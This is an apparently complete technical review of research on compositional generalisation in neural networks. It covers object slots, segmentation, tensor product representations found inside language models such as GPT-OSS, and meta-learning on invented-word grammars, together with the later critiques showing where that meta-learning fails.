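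The small number of object types in the hard version may explain this. It includes only about 38 of the 192 types, so each of the 24 combinations of size and material appears with fewer than two shapes on average. If teapots are the only large red leather objects in training, a model asked for the shape of one can answer "teapot" from its size and material, and training never corrects this. When a test picture contains a large red leather cone, the oracle's input includes the correct shape, but the answering model may have learned to use size and material as well. In the easy version, each combination of size and material appears with more than six of the eight shapes, so this shortcut often fails in training.

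This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Kapl and colleagues didn't examine which cues the oracle used. It matches Lippl and Stachenfeld's finding that a model can partly memorise its training combinations even when its input keeps the components separate. Representing objects separately allows a model to learn a general rule, but the training data still has to make that rule more useful than the shortcuts.

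After training on the hard version, the large model scored 41.4% with only the questions, 55.5% with slots and 76.2% with the objects' true properties. Better vision could add about 20 points, and the remaining 24 points to a perfect score depend on what the answering model learns. For nearly all models, training on about 16,000 pictures from the easy version worked at least as well as training on all 40,000 from the medium version.

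### Cutting objects out of the picture

Networks can separate objects without slots. Segmentation models trained on pictures with the objects outlined can outline objects in new pictures. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that these models have largely solved the problem slots were meant to solve.

A segmentation model called HQES produced more accurate masks than the slot methods on MOVi-E, a collection of artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects each. HQES was trained on about 151,000 pictures, none from MOVi-E, and its masks scored 63.8 out of 100 for overlap with the true objects. The best slot method, FT-DINOSAUR, scored 29.9, even though it also adjusts the weights of its pretrained image network. The comparison is uneven because HQES learned from object outlines, while the slot methods had to discover objects without any. That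 difference may not matter to a developer who only needs good masks.

Rubinstein and colleagues then used masks to help a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each object, places it on a grey background and gives it to CLIP separately. It then chooses which piece to treat as the main object in one of two ways. The first selects the piece for which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability. This requires knowing the correct label, so Rubinstein and colleagues use it only to measure what the masks could achieve. The second selects the piece about which a group of classifiers is most certain.

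The table shows accuracy on two image collections. Waterbirds places birds on land or water backgrounds, and its score is the accuracy on the group of pictures where the classifier does worst. The ImageNet-9 pictures show objects on unrelated backgrounds.

| Input to CLIP | How OCCAM chooses the object | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | – | 83.6% | 91.9% |
| Pieces from FT-DINOSAUR | Correct label | 92.1% | 93.8% |
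| Pieces from HQES | Correct label | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| Pieces from FT-DINOSAUR | Certainty | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Pieces from HQES | Certainty | 86.8% | 88.6% |

Without the correct label, most of the gain on Waterbirds disappears, and on ImageNet-9 the classifier does worse with the pieces than with the whole picture. So good masks can make a classifier more reliable on unfamiliar backgrounds, but only if something else identifies the relevant object.

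This experiment places familiar objects in new surroundings, so it is closer to Wiedemer and colleagues' setting than to Kapl and colleagues'. It gives no reason to expect that cutting out an object would help a network recognise a new combination of shape and material.

### Slots in vision-language models

Kapl and colleagues trained small answering models from scratch. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slots to extensively trained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They first trained a small network to convert visual vectors into a form the language model could use, then trained the network and the language model together on questions and instructions about pictures. They repeated the process with the original patch vectors for comparison.

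With the 7-billion-weight language model Vicuna, DINOv2's patches beat all three DINOv2-based slot methods on every test of photographs below. The slot figure is for whichever method did best on that test:

| Test | Patches | Best slot method |
|---|---|---|
| Is a named object in the picture? (POPE) | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Questions about objects and their relations (GQA) | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| Locate the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCO) | 67.4 | 45.1 |

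The largest loss was in locating objects, which suggests that using only a few slots discards much of the detail about position. Slots did better than patches on some questions about depth and distance. With a smaller language model, for instance, FT-DINOSAUR scored 58.8% on distance, compared with 55.3% for patches.

Seven slots may be too few for a photograph, so Dey and colleagues raised the number for FT-DINOSAUR to 64 and then 144. Its score on POPE went from 82.3 to 83.7 and then 83.2, still well below the 86.8 for patches. But they didn't retrain it with more slots, so a model designed for 144 might do better.

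Dey and colleagues also tested whether the masks or the slot vectors were at fault, by keeping each slot's mask but replacing its vector with the average of DINOv2's patch vectors inside the mask. For FT-DINOSAUR with seven slots, this raised the accuracy of a linear classifier for the object's category from 49.1% to 61.2%. It made no difference for DINOSAURv2, which stayed at 62.8%. They conclude that slot encoding loses information, but FT-DINOSAUR changes the weights of its image network and DINOSAURv2 does not, so the loss may come from that change and not from slots in general.

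Even the masks did not clearly improve on what DINOv2 already contains. Li and colleagues' probe was better than slots at deciding whether two patches belonged to the same small or medium-sized object. The slot method FT-DINOSAUR was better only for large objects, by 75.4% to 71.1%. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled objects.

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, ran a similar comparison and got fairly similar figures. Dey and colleagues emphasise that slots lost, but Singh and colleagues describe them as competitive and emphasise that they came close with seven vectors instead of 196. With the language model Qwen2-7B, DINOv2 scored 61.8% on GQA and the best slot model scored 58.3%. On SugarCrepe, where the model has to reject captions with changes such as swapped attributes, the scores were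 88.1% and 83.2%.

Neither comparison controls which combinations appeared in training. They show that slots lose useful information about photographs, but they can't show whether slots help networks generalise to new combinations once that loss is taken into account.

Dey and colleagues also found that models with patch vectors could benefit from dividing a picture into objects. They used an object detector to find the objects mentioned in a question and blacked out the rest of the picture. This raised the POPE score of the vision-language model Qwen-2.5-VL from 78.7 to 81.9. In another test, they replaced only the background's patch vectors with those from the blacked-out picture, and the score still rose to 81.5. The irrelevant objects therefore interfered inside the language model, after the image network had processed the picture. Object masks could help there by selecting patches, without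 compressing each object into a single vector.

### What a person can inspect and change

Unlike most networks, a network with slots gives people a short list of the parts of a picture, with a mask showing the region each slot accounts for. A person can also add a slot from one picture to the slots of another and have the decoder draw the result, as Wiedemer and colleagues do in training. If the decoder is additive, the person knows in advance that this won't change how the other slots are drawn.

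Changing how one object looks in a picture also tends to affect only one slot. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, trained four object-centric methods on five sets of artificial pictures. They then gave one object an unfamiliar colour, shape or texture, in one case using the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. Small networks could still predict the properties of the other objects from their slots about as well as before. Cropping the whole picture, covering part of it or showing more objects than in training was more disruptive, and how much more depended on the method.

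How a slot encodes its object's properties is much less clear. Brady and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a slot contains everything about one object, but allows any reversible rearrangement of that information, so colour, size and position could be mixed across the slot's numbers. A person can know that a vector stands for a cup and still need a trained probe to find out the cup's colour, or a separate experiment to learn how to change the colour without moving the cup.

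A slot with a clean mask can also contain some information about other objects. Brady and colleagues found this when they tested existing methods whose slots had more room than the objects needed. The decoder presumably ignored the extra information, so it didn't show in the masks, but a later network that reads the slots directly could still use it. Deleting the cup's slot therefore may not remove all information about the cup.

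It is also hard to tell which slots an answer depends on. Singh and colleagues calculated how sensitive each answer was to small changes in each slot, then selected as many of the most influential slots as there were relevant objects. Their score measures how well the masks of these slots overlap with the relevant objects, and counts wrong answers as zero. With Qwen2-7B, DINOSAURv2 answered 68.5% of questions correctly but scored only 12.4 out of 100. A related score that ignores which slots were influential was 33.2, so imprecise masks explain only part of the low score. The model often seems to get the right answer from slots that cover something else, although sensitivity to small changes is an imperfect measure of what an answer relies on.

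## Do ordinary language models already contain symbol-like structure?

Slots keep objects separate by giving each one its own vector. Ordinary language models have no slots, and most of their training rewards only predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). But they still have to track who did what to whom, and a plain sum of word vectors doesn't preserve that information.

McCoy and colleagues propose that ordinary networks learn to solve this problem with tensor products. Paul Smolensky, one of the four researchers, had suggested tensor products in 1990 as a way for networks to store symbols. If the proposal is right, training produces a structure that can be written as an equation, without anyone building it in.

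### Multiplying words by positions

A tensor product representation of a sentence assigns a vector to each word, called a filler, and to each position, called a role. Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its position's vector binds the two and gives a grid of numbers. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

Suppose cats = (1,0), dogs = (0,1), subject = (1,0) and object = (0,1). For *cats chase dogs*, leaving out the verb, the sum is

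$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{object}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For *dogs chase cats*, it is

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{object}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

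The two matrices differ, although adding the word vectors gives (1,1) for both sentences. Including the verb would add the same matrix to both. To find the subject, you multiply the matrix by the vector for the subject role, which here gives the first column. That column is (1,0), or cats, in the first sentence and (0,1), or dogs, in the second.

With these simple vectors, each pairing of a word and a position has its own cell, so the scheme looks like a table with a separate entry for each combination. Unlike such a table, it gives *cats* as subject and *kittens* as subject similar codes when the two words have similar vectors. It also uses a single rule to produce the code for any word in any position.

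A network's activity is a list, not a grid, so McCoy and colleagues add a final step:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. The matrix $W$ turns the grid into a list of the right length, possibly stretching and rotating it, and $b$ shifts the result.

### Putting the fitted vectors back

Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors follow this equation:

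1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles they expect, such as letters and their places in a list.
2. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the equation's output is close to the network's own vectors.
3. On new inputs, the researchers replace the network's vectors with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

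They first trained small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The best version of the equation defined a letter's role as its distance from both ends of the list. With the substituted vectors, average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve pairings of design and task, and 97.3% for the other. A version that gave every letter the same role, and so ignored order, did poorly on these tasks but worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The networks seem to encode order mainly when their task requires it.

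The researchers then studied seven language models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. They examined the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, since this is the first point where the model has processed every word. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. With simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, the decoder made no mistakes with either the real vectors or the fitted ones.

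With more varied sentences, the decoder reconstructed more from the fitted vectors than from the real ones. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the fitted vectors and 71% from the real ones, although it was trained only on real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model follows the equation imperfectly and that the fitted vectors are a cleaned-up version of the real ones. The fitted vectors also have an advantage because the equation computes them from the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that the model's vectors have lost.

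Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how much of the variation in the vectors such an equation explains. It explained over 90% in models designed to summarise text as a single vector, but the guaranteed minimum was only 60% for the vectors that ordinary language models produce at full stops. The unexplained variation could be noise or information that the equation leaves out. For the varied sentences, roles based on word order worked better than grammatical roles such as "subject", even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis.

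### Moving an adjective inside GPT-OSS

The decoder was a new network, so its success doesn't show that a language model itself uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the prompt in all 25 layers, then let the model produce its own answer.

The test had GPT-OSS evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3, choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, predict the output of short Python functions, and rewrite sentences in three ways. The researchers defined roles for each task, such as "second letter in the list called x", and assumed that each token's vector stores all the earlier tokens as well as its own. With the substituted vectors, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Equations in which each vector stored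 only one token did worse.

They could also edit part of a representation. To move *polite* in *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, they subtracted the equation's vector for *polite* as an adjective of the object and added the one for *polite* as an adjective of the subject:

new vector = old vector − (polite ⊗ object adjective) + (polite ⊗ subject adjective)

$W$ is applied to both products. GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence had been *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. When the task was to change sentences to the present tense, such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89% for phrases such as "near the doctor". The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90.3%.

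An edit might succeed merely by changing a word's place in the sequence. To check this, the researchers used pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two places but between different grammatical positions. For example, *popular* moves from fifth to eighth place when it leaves *tutor* for *librarian* in both of these sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
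- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In sentences like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. If only word order mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable. But with clauses such as "who the professor stops", the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time, so word order seems to have some influence too.

These results support the claim that the structure helps people understand the network, with some limits. The simple sentences combined 80 nouns and 16 verbs in 102,400 ways, and the equation describes them all with 96 word vectors and three role vectors. The equation also lets a person predict what an edit will do. But for GPT-OSS, $W$ alone contains 28.8 million numbers, too many for anyone to read directly. A word's position also isn't stored in one place. Changing which word appeared usually required editing only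 that word's own vectors, but moving a word was much less reliable unless the researchers also edited the vectors of later tokens.

### Could the fit create the structure?

With a flexible enough method, a researcher can find almost any structure in almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any deep network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In its experiments, even networks with random weights could be matched to algorithms almost perfectly.

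DISCOVER allows only one form of equation, which rules out most such mappings. But if the filler and role vectors are long enough, the equation can still give every pairing of word and position its own unrelated vector, in which case the mapping would not be systematic.

McCoy and colleagues tested for this with two networks whose representations they had set themselves. One used tensor products, and the other used a random vector for each pairing of letter and position. DISCOVER fitted both well, so a good fit on the pairings used for fitting is not evidence that their representations share parts. When the researchers left some pairings out of the fitting, the equation still worked for those pairings in the first network but failed completely in the second.

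They then left out pairings when fitting the trained networks. If the pairings in a network had unrelated vectors, the best the equation could do with $n$ left-out items would be to place them in the remaining positions at random, which is right once in $n!$ tries. The table gives results from the data that the researchers used to tune the method:

| Vectors | Left-out pairings per example | Chance | Accuracy |
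|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word lists in three language models | 5 | 0.8% | 86–90% |
| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, turning sentences into the passive | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, logic | 2 | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 43% |

Tuning slightly inflates these figures, but separate tests on other pairings were also well above chance for nearly everything except arithmetic. The method needed a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary, and without it, accuracy on the five-word lists was zero. The penalty alone can't explain the success, because the equation had to predict vectors that the language model had produced independently.

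Having more roles doesn't seem to explain the results either. For the networks that copied, reversed or interleaved letters, 21 roles based on position always beat 729 roles based on neighbouring letters. But in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the equation that worked best also had the most roles, so the extra flexibility may have helped there.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found similar structure in a network that plays the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of each square from the network's activity. The paper broke these probes down into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a matrix that binds them, then rebuilt the original probes from those parts. Zhang and McCoy likewise built probes for the subject, verb and object from one fitted equation, and these largely matched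 the accuracy of probes trained separately. Directions that look unrelated may therefore be one set of word vectors in different roles.

McCoy and colleagues did not compare their language models with untrained ones of the same design. Such a comparison would show how much of the structure comes from training and how much from the way a transformer combines vectors.

### Why predicting the next word might be enough

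The language models in these experiments had no objective that rewarded them for representing roles or concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theory of why next-token prediction might produce concepts anyway. They assume that hidden concepts $c$, such as a text's language and sentiment, generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. It follows that

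$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

The context affects the next token only through the probabilities of the concepts, so a network that predicts well has a reason to encode those probabilities. Under the theory's conditions, the vector $f(x)$ in the network's last layer is approximately

$$f(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c\mid x)]_c+b$$

The bracket lists the logarithm of the probability of every combination of concepts, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ is a constant.

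The logarithm connects this result to additive representations. Suppose a passage is 90% likely to be French and, independently, 80% likely to be cheerful. The probability of both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and log 0.72 = log 0.9 + log 0.8. Each concept therefore adds its own contribution to the vector.

The theory assumes that the network has learned the true probabilities perfectly, that the context and next token almost determine the concepts, and that the output vectors for different tokens point in enough different directions. It also assumes that changing the next token shifts the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, which keeps the error small. But $A$ is built from those same shifts, so this assumption also shrinks the term that contains the concepts, and it isn't obvious that this term stays large compared with the error.

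Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on 27 concepts in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. They took words that differ in one concept, calculated the difference between their vectors, and trained a linear classifier for each concept. As predicted, each classifier aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the others. Some of this alignment is expected because the classifiers were trained on the same words used to calculate the differences.

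The theory describes its hidden concepts as human-interpretable, but the proof doesn't require them to be concepts that people have names for. The theory also doesn't explain how a network binds words to roles, unless "cats is the subject" counts as a separate concept.

Even so, the theory and the letter experiments suggest that ordinary training can produce this kind of structure when good predictions depend on it. Text provides much of the necessary variety, since common nouns appear as both subjects and objects with many different verbs. Training on text therefore provides more compositional guidance than the objective alone would. McCoy and colleagues note that the structure may depend on data produced by people who already use symbols, and that language models receive orders of magnitude more text than children do.

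### Compositional inside, unreliable on new combinations

Neural networks often fail to use a familiar word in a new grammatical role. If a network has one vector for *hedgehog* and another for "grammatical object", it should be able to combine them without having processed a sentence that does so. In COGS, a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks turn English sentences into descriptions of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) cites transformer scores of 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new combinations.

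McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appear in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that stores one vector per word in a table, where *king* − *man* + *woman* is close to *queen*. If *queen* had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place, so the table would be compositional only for the words it had learned.

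This is compatible with the successful tests on left-out pairings. The researchers left those pairings out only when fitting the equation. The language models had probably processed most of the words in those positions many times during training. The tests therefore show that the vectors for familiar pairings follow a common pattern, but not that the network would extend that pattern to a new pairing.

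The word2vec example shows only that the explanation is possible. A transformer computes a vector for each new sentence instead of looking one up, so it could in principle apply the pattern to a new combination. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) provides some behavioural support for the explanation. In its experiments with invented people, GPT-2 models learned to combine two facts about a person, but only for people who had appeared in such combinations during pretraining. However, these are small models trained on artificial data, and the results don't show whether the representations caused the failure.

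The fault could also lie in later processing. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether models correctly infer that someone who set a new record set a record, but that an alleged thief may not be a thief. Linear probes found relevant information in every model, but the models' answers were much less consistent. On one test, Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 before it was trained to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. The higher score may not reflect understanding, because three other models scored exactly 78.49, which suggests that they gave the same answer almost every time. The paper didn't test whether the models used the information the probes found.

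An and Du tried to improve the representations directly. They trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice", penalizing them when another small network couldn't predict the vector for the whole phrase from the vectors for its parts. The penalty improved accuracy on new combinations when the training data contained random extra words. But they defined the phrase's vector as the average of its parts' vectors, which is easy to predict even if the transformer doesn't represent the phrase's meaning. The improvement therefore isn't good evidence of better composition.

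An experiment with DISCOVER could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train a network without *hedgehog* as an object, fit the equation to the pairings in the training data, and then replace the network's vector for a missing pairing with the one the equation predicts. If the network then answered correctly, the problem would be that it had failed to build the right representation. If it still failed, a well-formed representation would not be enough, and training would also have to teach the later layers to use it.

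## Does practice on compositional tasks teach general rules?

Networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new role, such as when *hedgehog* is the object of a sentence for the first time. One possible remedy is to train them on thousands of small puzzles in which words change meaning from one puzzle to the next. Solving each puzzle requires combining words in ways its examples don't show.

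Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, call this method meta-learning for compositionality. A small transformer trained this way matched people on a test of new combinations, and they concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Later tests support the narrower conclusion that the network becomes very good at fitting new words into practised patterns but often fails to apply a rule that its examples demonstrate.

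### One episode

Each puzzle, or episode, has a hidden grammar that turns invented words into rows of coloured circles. In the episode that Lake and Baroni used to test people, *dax* means red, *wif* green, *lug* blue and *zup* yellow. Three more words are functions, which act on the words around them:

- *fep* repeats the word before it three times, so *dax fep* is red, red, red.
- *blicket* puts the word before it on both sides of the word after it, so *wif blicket dax* is green, red, green.
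- *kiki* swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so *dax kiki lug* is blue, red.

The learner never receives these rules. It gets 14 study examples, which define the colour words, demonstrate each function and combine some functions to show that *kiki* applies last. *Zup* appears only on its own. The learner then has to answer queries such as *wif blicket zup kiki zup fep*:

1. *wif blicket zup* gives green, yellow, green.
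2. *zup fep* gives yellow, yellow, yellow.
3. *kiki* puts the result of *zup fep* in front, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, green, yellow, green.

The network receives the query and all the study examples as one input. During training on 100,000 episodes with different grammars, its weights change to make correct answers more likely. The weights stay fixed during testing, so anything the network infers about a new grammar exists only in its activations for that input.

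Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that this method is closer to ordinary pretraining than to most meta-learning, in which the weights keep changing while a network learns a new task. With fixed weights, the network can't learn a word from outside its small vocabulary, so its "new" words are old ones with new meanings.

### The comparison with people

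Lake and Baroni gave the same queries to 25 people, who learned the functions in stages and could look at the study examples while answering.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the output was longer than in any study example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers from the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer instead, the most systematic of ten training runs made no mistakes.

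Lake and Baroni built part of the match with people into the training data. They replaced some correct answers with human-like mistakes, at roughly the rate that people made them, so a network that learned the data well would make mistakes about as often as people do. The perfect score is better evidence that the network had learned to combine words.

The method also worked on two existing tests, for which the researchers created practice episodes by repeatedly reassigning the meanings of words already in the data. In the command task where "jump" appears only on its own in training, it cut the error rate on new commands from 99.27% to 0.22%. On the parts of COGS that test words in new roles, errors fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But when commands required longer outputs than in training, or sentences had new structures, the network got every answer wrong.

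Lake and Baroni acknowledge this limit. They expect success when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the query differs from every study example. They don't expect a standard network to handle kinds of episode it hasn't practised. The strength of their evidence about general rules therefore depends on how much the test episodes differed from the practice ones.

### How new were the test grammars?

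In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained another transformer of the same kind. It answered 95.2% of new queries correctly on the 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni released.

They then compared the grammars with those in training, ignoring which word had which meaning. A function that repeats the preceding word three times has the same form whether it is called *fep* or *dax*. In 178 of the 200 grammars, the three functions had forms that had already occurred together in a training grammar. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained an unfamiliar form. Woydt and colleagues had earlier reported 179 reused combinations.

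Most queries were also simple. About three quarters of those in training used at most one function, and the validation queries were similar. When the main function could take a whole phrase on either side, accuracy was only 74.0%.

The network also did badly in some episodes, which the average score doesn't show. In one episode that Woydt and colleagues examined, one word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice", but the only example using the word for "twice" also used the word for "thrice". The network often repeated things three times when the answer required two, and only 41% of its sampled answers in that episode were correct.

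A network could do well on these episodes by relying on practised patterns, but this doesn't prove Lake and Baroni's network did. To find out, researchers have to change the patterns.

### Changing one thing at a time

Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned to apply rules:

- **Benchmark evidence** is accuracy on new episodes generated in the same way as the training episodes.
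- **Behavioural evidence** comes from changing one feature, such as the length of the query, and checking whether the network still applies the rules in its study examples.
- **Grammar-level evidence** requires researchers to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal activity and show that it accounts for the network's answers.

The first two come from their own experiments. The table shows some of the retrained transformer's behavioural results. A function's arguments are the words or phrases it acts on.

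| Test | Accuracy on new queries | Practised in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts of a rule in a new pairing | 95.3% | The parts, but not the pairing |
| Query of two words | 98.4% | Yes |
| Query of eight words | 64.5% | Yes |
| Query of nine words | 16.3% | No |
| Function word placed before its only argument | 45% | No |
| Function with three arguments | 34% | No |
| Function that returns its one argument unchanged | 0% | No |

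The last function is like the word "once". If *dax* means red, then *dax once* also means red. Willkomm and colleagues call this a one-reference rule because its output refers to the argument a single time. Every function in training produced at least two circles, so the transformer had learned that functions make the output longer. When the researchers applied "once" to a single colour word, the transformer nearly always gave the colour twice, though a person might find this function the easiest of all.

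Lake and Baroni's caveat covers that failure and the collapse on nine-word queries, but not the decline in accuracy from two to eight words, because training included all of those lengths. The network still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples in this test, so it could read them. Accuracy also fell on longer queries that contained only colour words and no functions. Part of the problem therefore seems to be keeping track of a long sequence rather than applying a rule.

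The success with new pairings is less impressive than it sounds because, although the hidden grammar was new, its examples resembled those seen in training. During training, rules that produce seven circles had occurred only with functions that can take phrases. The researchers then paired these rules with functions that take single words. But training outputs were limited to eight circles, so the seven-circle functions had almost always acted on single words anyway.

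Extra study examples could even make the network worse. In freshly generated episodes, the transformer answered about 90% of new queries correctly with 14 study examples, but only 2% with 40. More examples should help someone trying to infer rules, but this network had always practised with 14, and the additional ones made its input much longer. A recurrent network that Willkomm and colleagues trained for comparison stayed above 80%, though it did worse than the transformer on most other tests.

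### The parts are right and the whole is wrong

In the most telling experiment, every ingredient was familiar. The study examples demonstrated two functions: *f*, which swaps its arguments, and *g*, which keeps them in order. The examples also showed the two functions together and determined how to group a query that contained both. For the query *a f b g c f d*, where *a* to *d* are colour words, the correct steps are:

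1. *b g c* gives *b c*.
2. *a f* (*b c*) gives *b c a*.
3. (*b c a*) *f d* gives *d b c a*.

The researchers presented the first two steps as one query, *a f b g c*, and the last step as another, *b c a f d*. They repeated this for 5,000 such sets of queries, with the same study examples for all three queries in a set:

| Query | Correct |
|---|---|
| Inner part: *a f b g c* | 100% |
| Outer part: *b c a f d* | 98.8% |
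| Whole: *a f b g c f d* | 0% |

In 80.5% of cases, the transformer answered the whole query with *d c b a*, a complete reversal that would be correct if *g* did the same thing as *f*. No way of grouping the original query produces that answer.

A version that Lake and Baroni had trained without human-like mistakes also scored zero on the whole query, so those mistakes can't be the cause. This version made different errors. In 54% of cases it answered *b a d c*, the result of applying *g* last, and another 36% of its answers fitted some other grouping. It seems to have used the right functions but grouped them incorrectly, even though it grouped the inner part correctly when given that part alone.

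The transformer did better on some other combinations of three functions. It answered *f f f* queries perfectly, and its accuracy on the remaining mixed combinations ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%. People might not all give the intended answer either, because the study examples determine the grouping only for someone who knows what kinds of grammar the designers allowed.

Training on more chains of three functions might fix this particular failure, but Willkomm and colleagues argue that it would add one more practised pattern without enabling the network to derive the next one. They propose testing this directly by training on a wider range of episodes and seeing whether the failure disappears or moves to longer or less familiar chains.

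### Why behaviour can't reveal the grammar

All of these experiments examine only a network's answers, so they can show that it isn't applying a rule consistently, but not how it produced its correct answers. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the problem with a language whose only sentences are *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of these sentences and their meanings would be enough to pass every test, but it wouldn't provide the explanation of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about systematic representations, which systematic behaviour doesn't guarantee.

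Grammar-level evidence would require finding the rules inside the network. In the episode with *dax* and *fep*, researchers would need to read from the network's activity that *fep* means "three times", do the same for the other words, and show that the recovered rules predict the network's answers, including its mistakes. Willkomm and colleagues didn't attempt this. Their behavioural results show that practice did not make the network reliably systematic, but they don't establish what it learned instead.

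### An independent test and Lake's suggestion

Willkomm and Woydt's groups overlap, but Goodale and Mascarenhas reached similar conclusions independently. They tested the version of Lake and Baroni's model trained only on correct answers, using queries of the form *wif blicket zup kiki zup fep*. Across all assignments of words to meanings, it gave the intended answer 46% of the time. Accuracy was 62% when the word that appeared only on its own meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, though the colour should make no difference.

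Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might be to blame. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy to 64%, so the order explained part of the failure. But a learner that had inferred the rules wouldn't depend on the order. About half of the original errors, and a larger share of those after shuffling, followed another possible grouping of the words. If those answers count as correct, accuracy rises to 70% with the original order and 86% with shuffling.

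Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast these results with the network's success on a similar query that used the held-out word for all three colours, as in *zup blicket zup kiki zup fep*. That comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the answer is six yellow circles in any order and so can't reveal mistakes about order or grouping.

A better test was to retrain the network without any rules that produce four circles, while keeping those that produce two, three, and five to eight. The retrained network couldn't reliably repeat a word four times, even with study examples of that rule. Practice at repeating words fewer and more times hadn't taught it a general rule for repetition that extended to four.

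Irie and Lake (2024) make a broader case for the method in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that networks can overcome several long-standing weaknesses if training rewards the missing skill and lets them practise it. The paper came before these criticisms, but a natural response based on it is that the network needed more varied practice.

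### Practice with shapes on a grid

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the method outside language. Its puzzles show coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid before and after a change, such as a rotation, a reflection or a move of one square. In each episode, hidden rules determine how an object changes based on its shape, its colour or the presence of a particular neighbour. For example, L-shaped objects might move down and green objects might flip, so a green L would do both.

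The network receives 12 study examples, six showing a single change and six showing two changes together. The network then has to draw the result for an object that meets all three conditions. The researchers also kept some sets of three changes out of training. For example, a network might practise moving, rotating and reflecting an object, and then have to move, rotate and extend one at test.

A transformer with 5.7 million weights drew 78.26% of the new grids perfectly. The average over four splits of the data into training and test sets was 86.73%. When the researchers allowed more kinds of movement, extension and colour, a newly trained network reached 88.10%.

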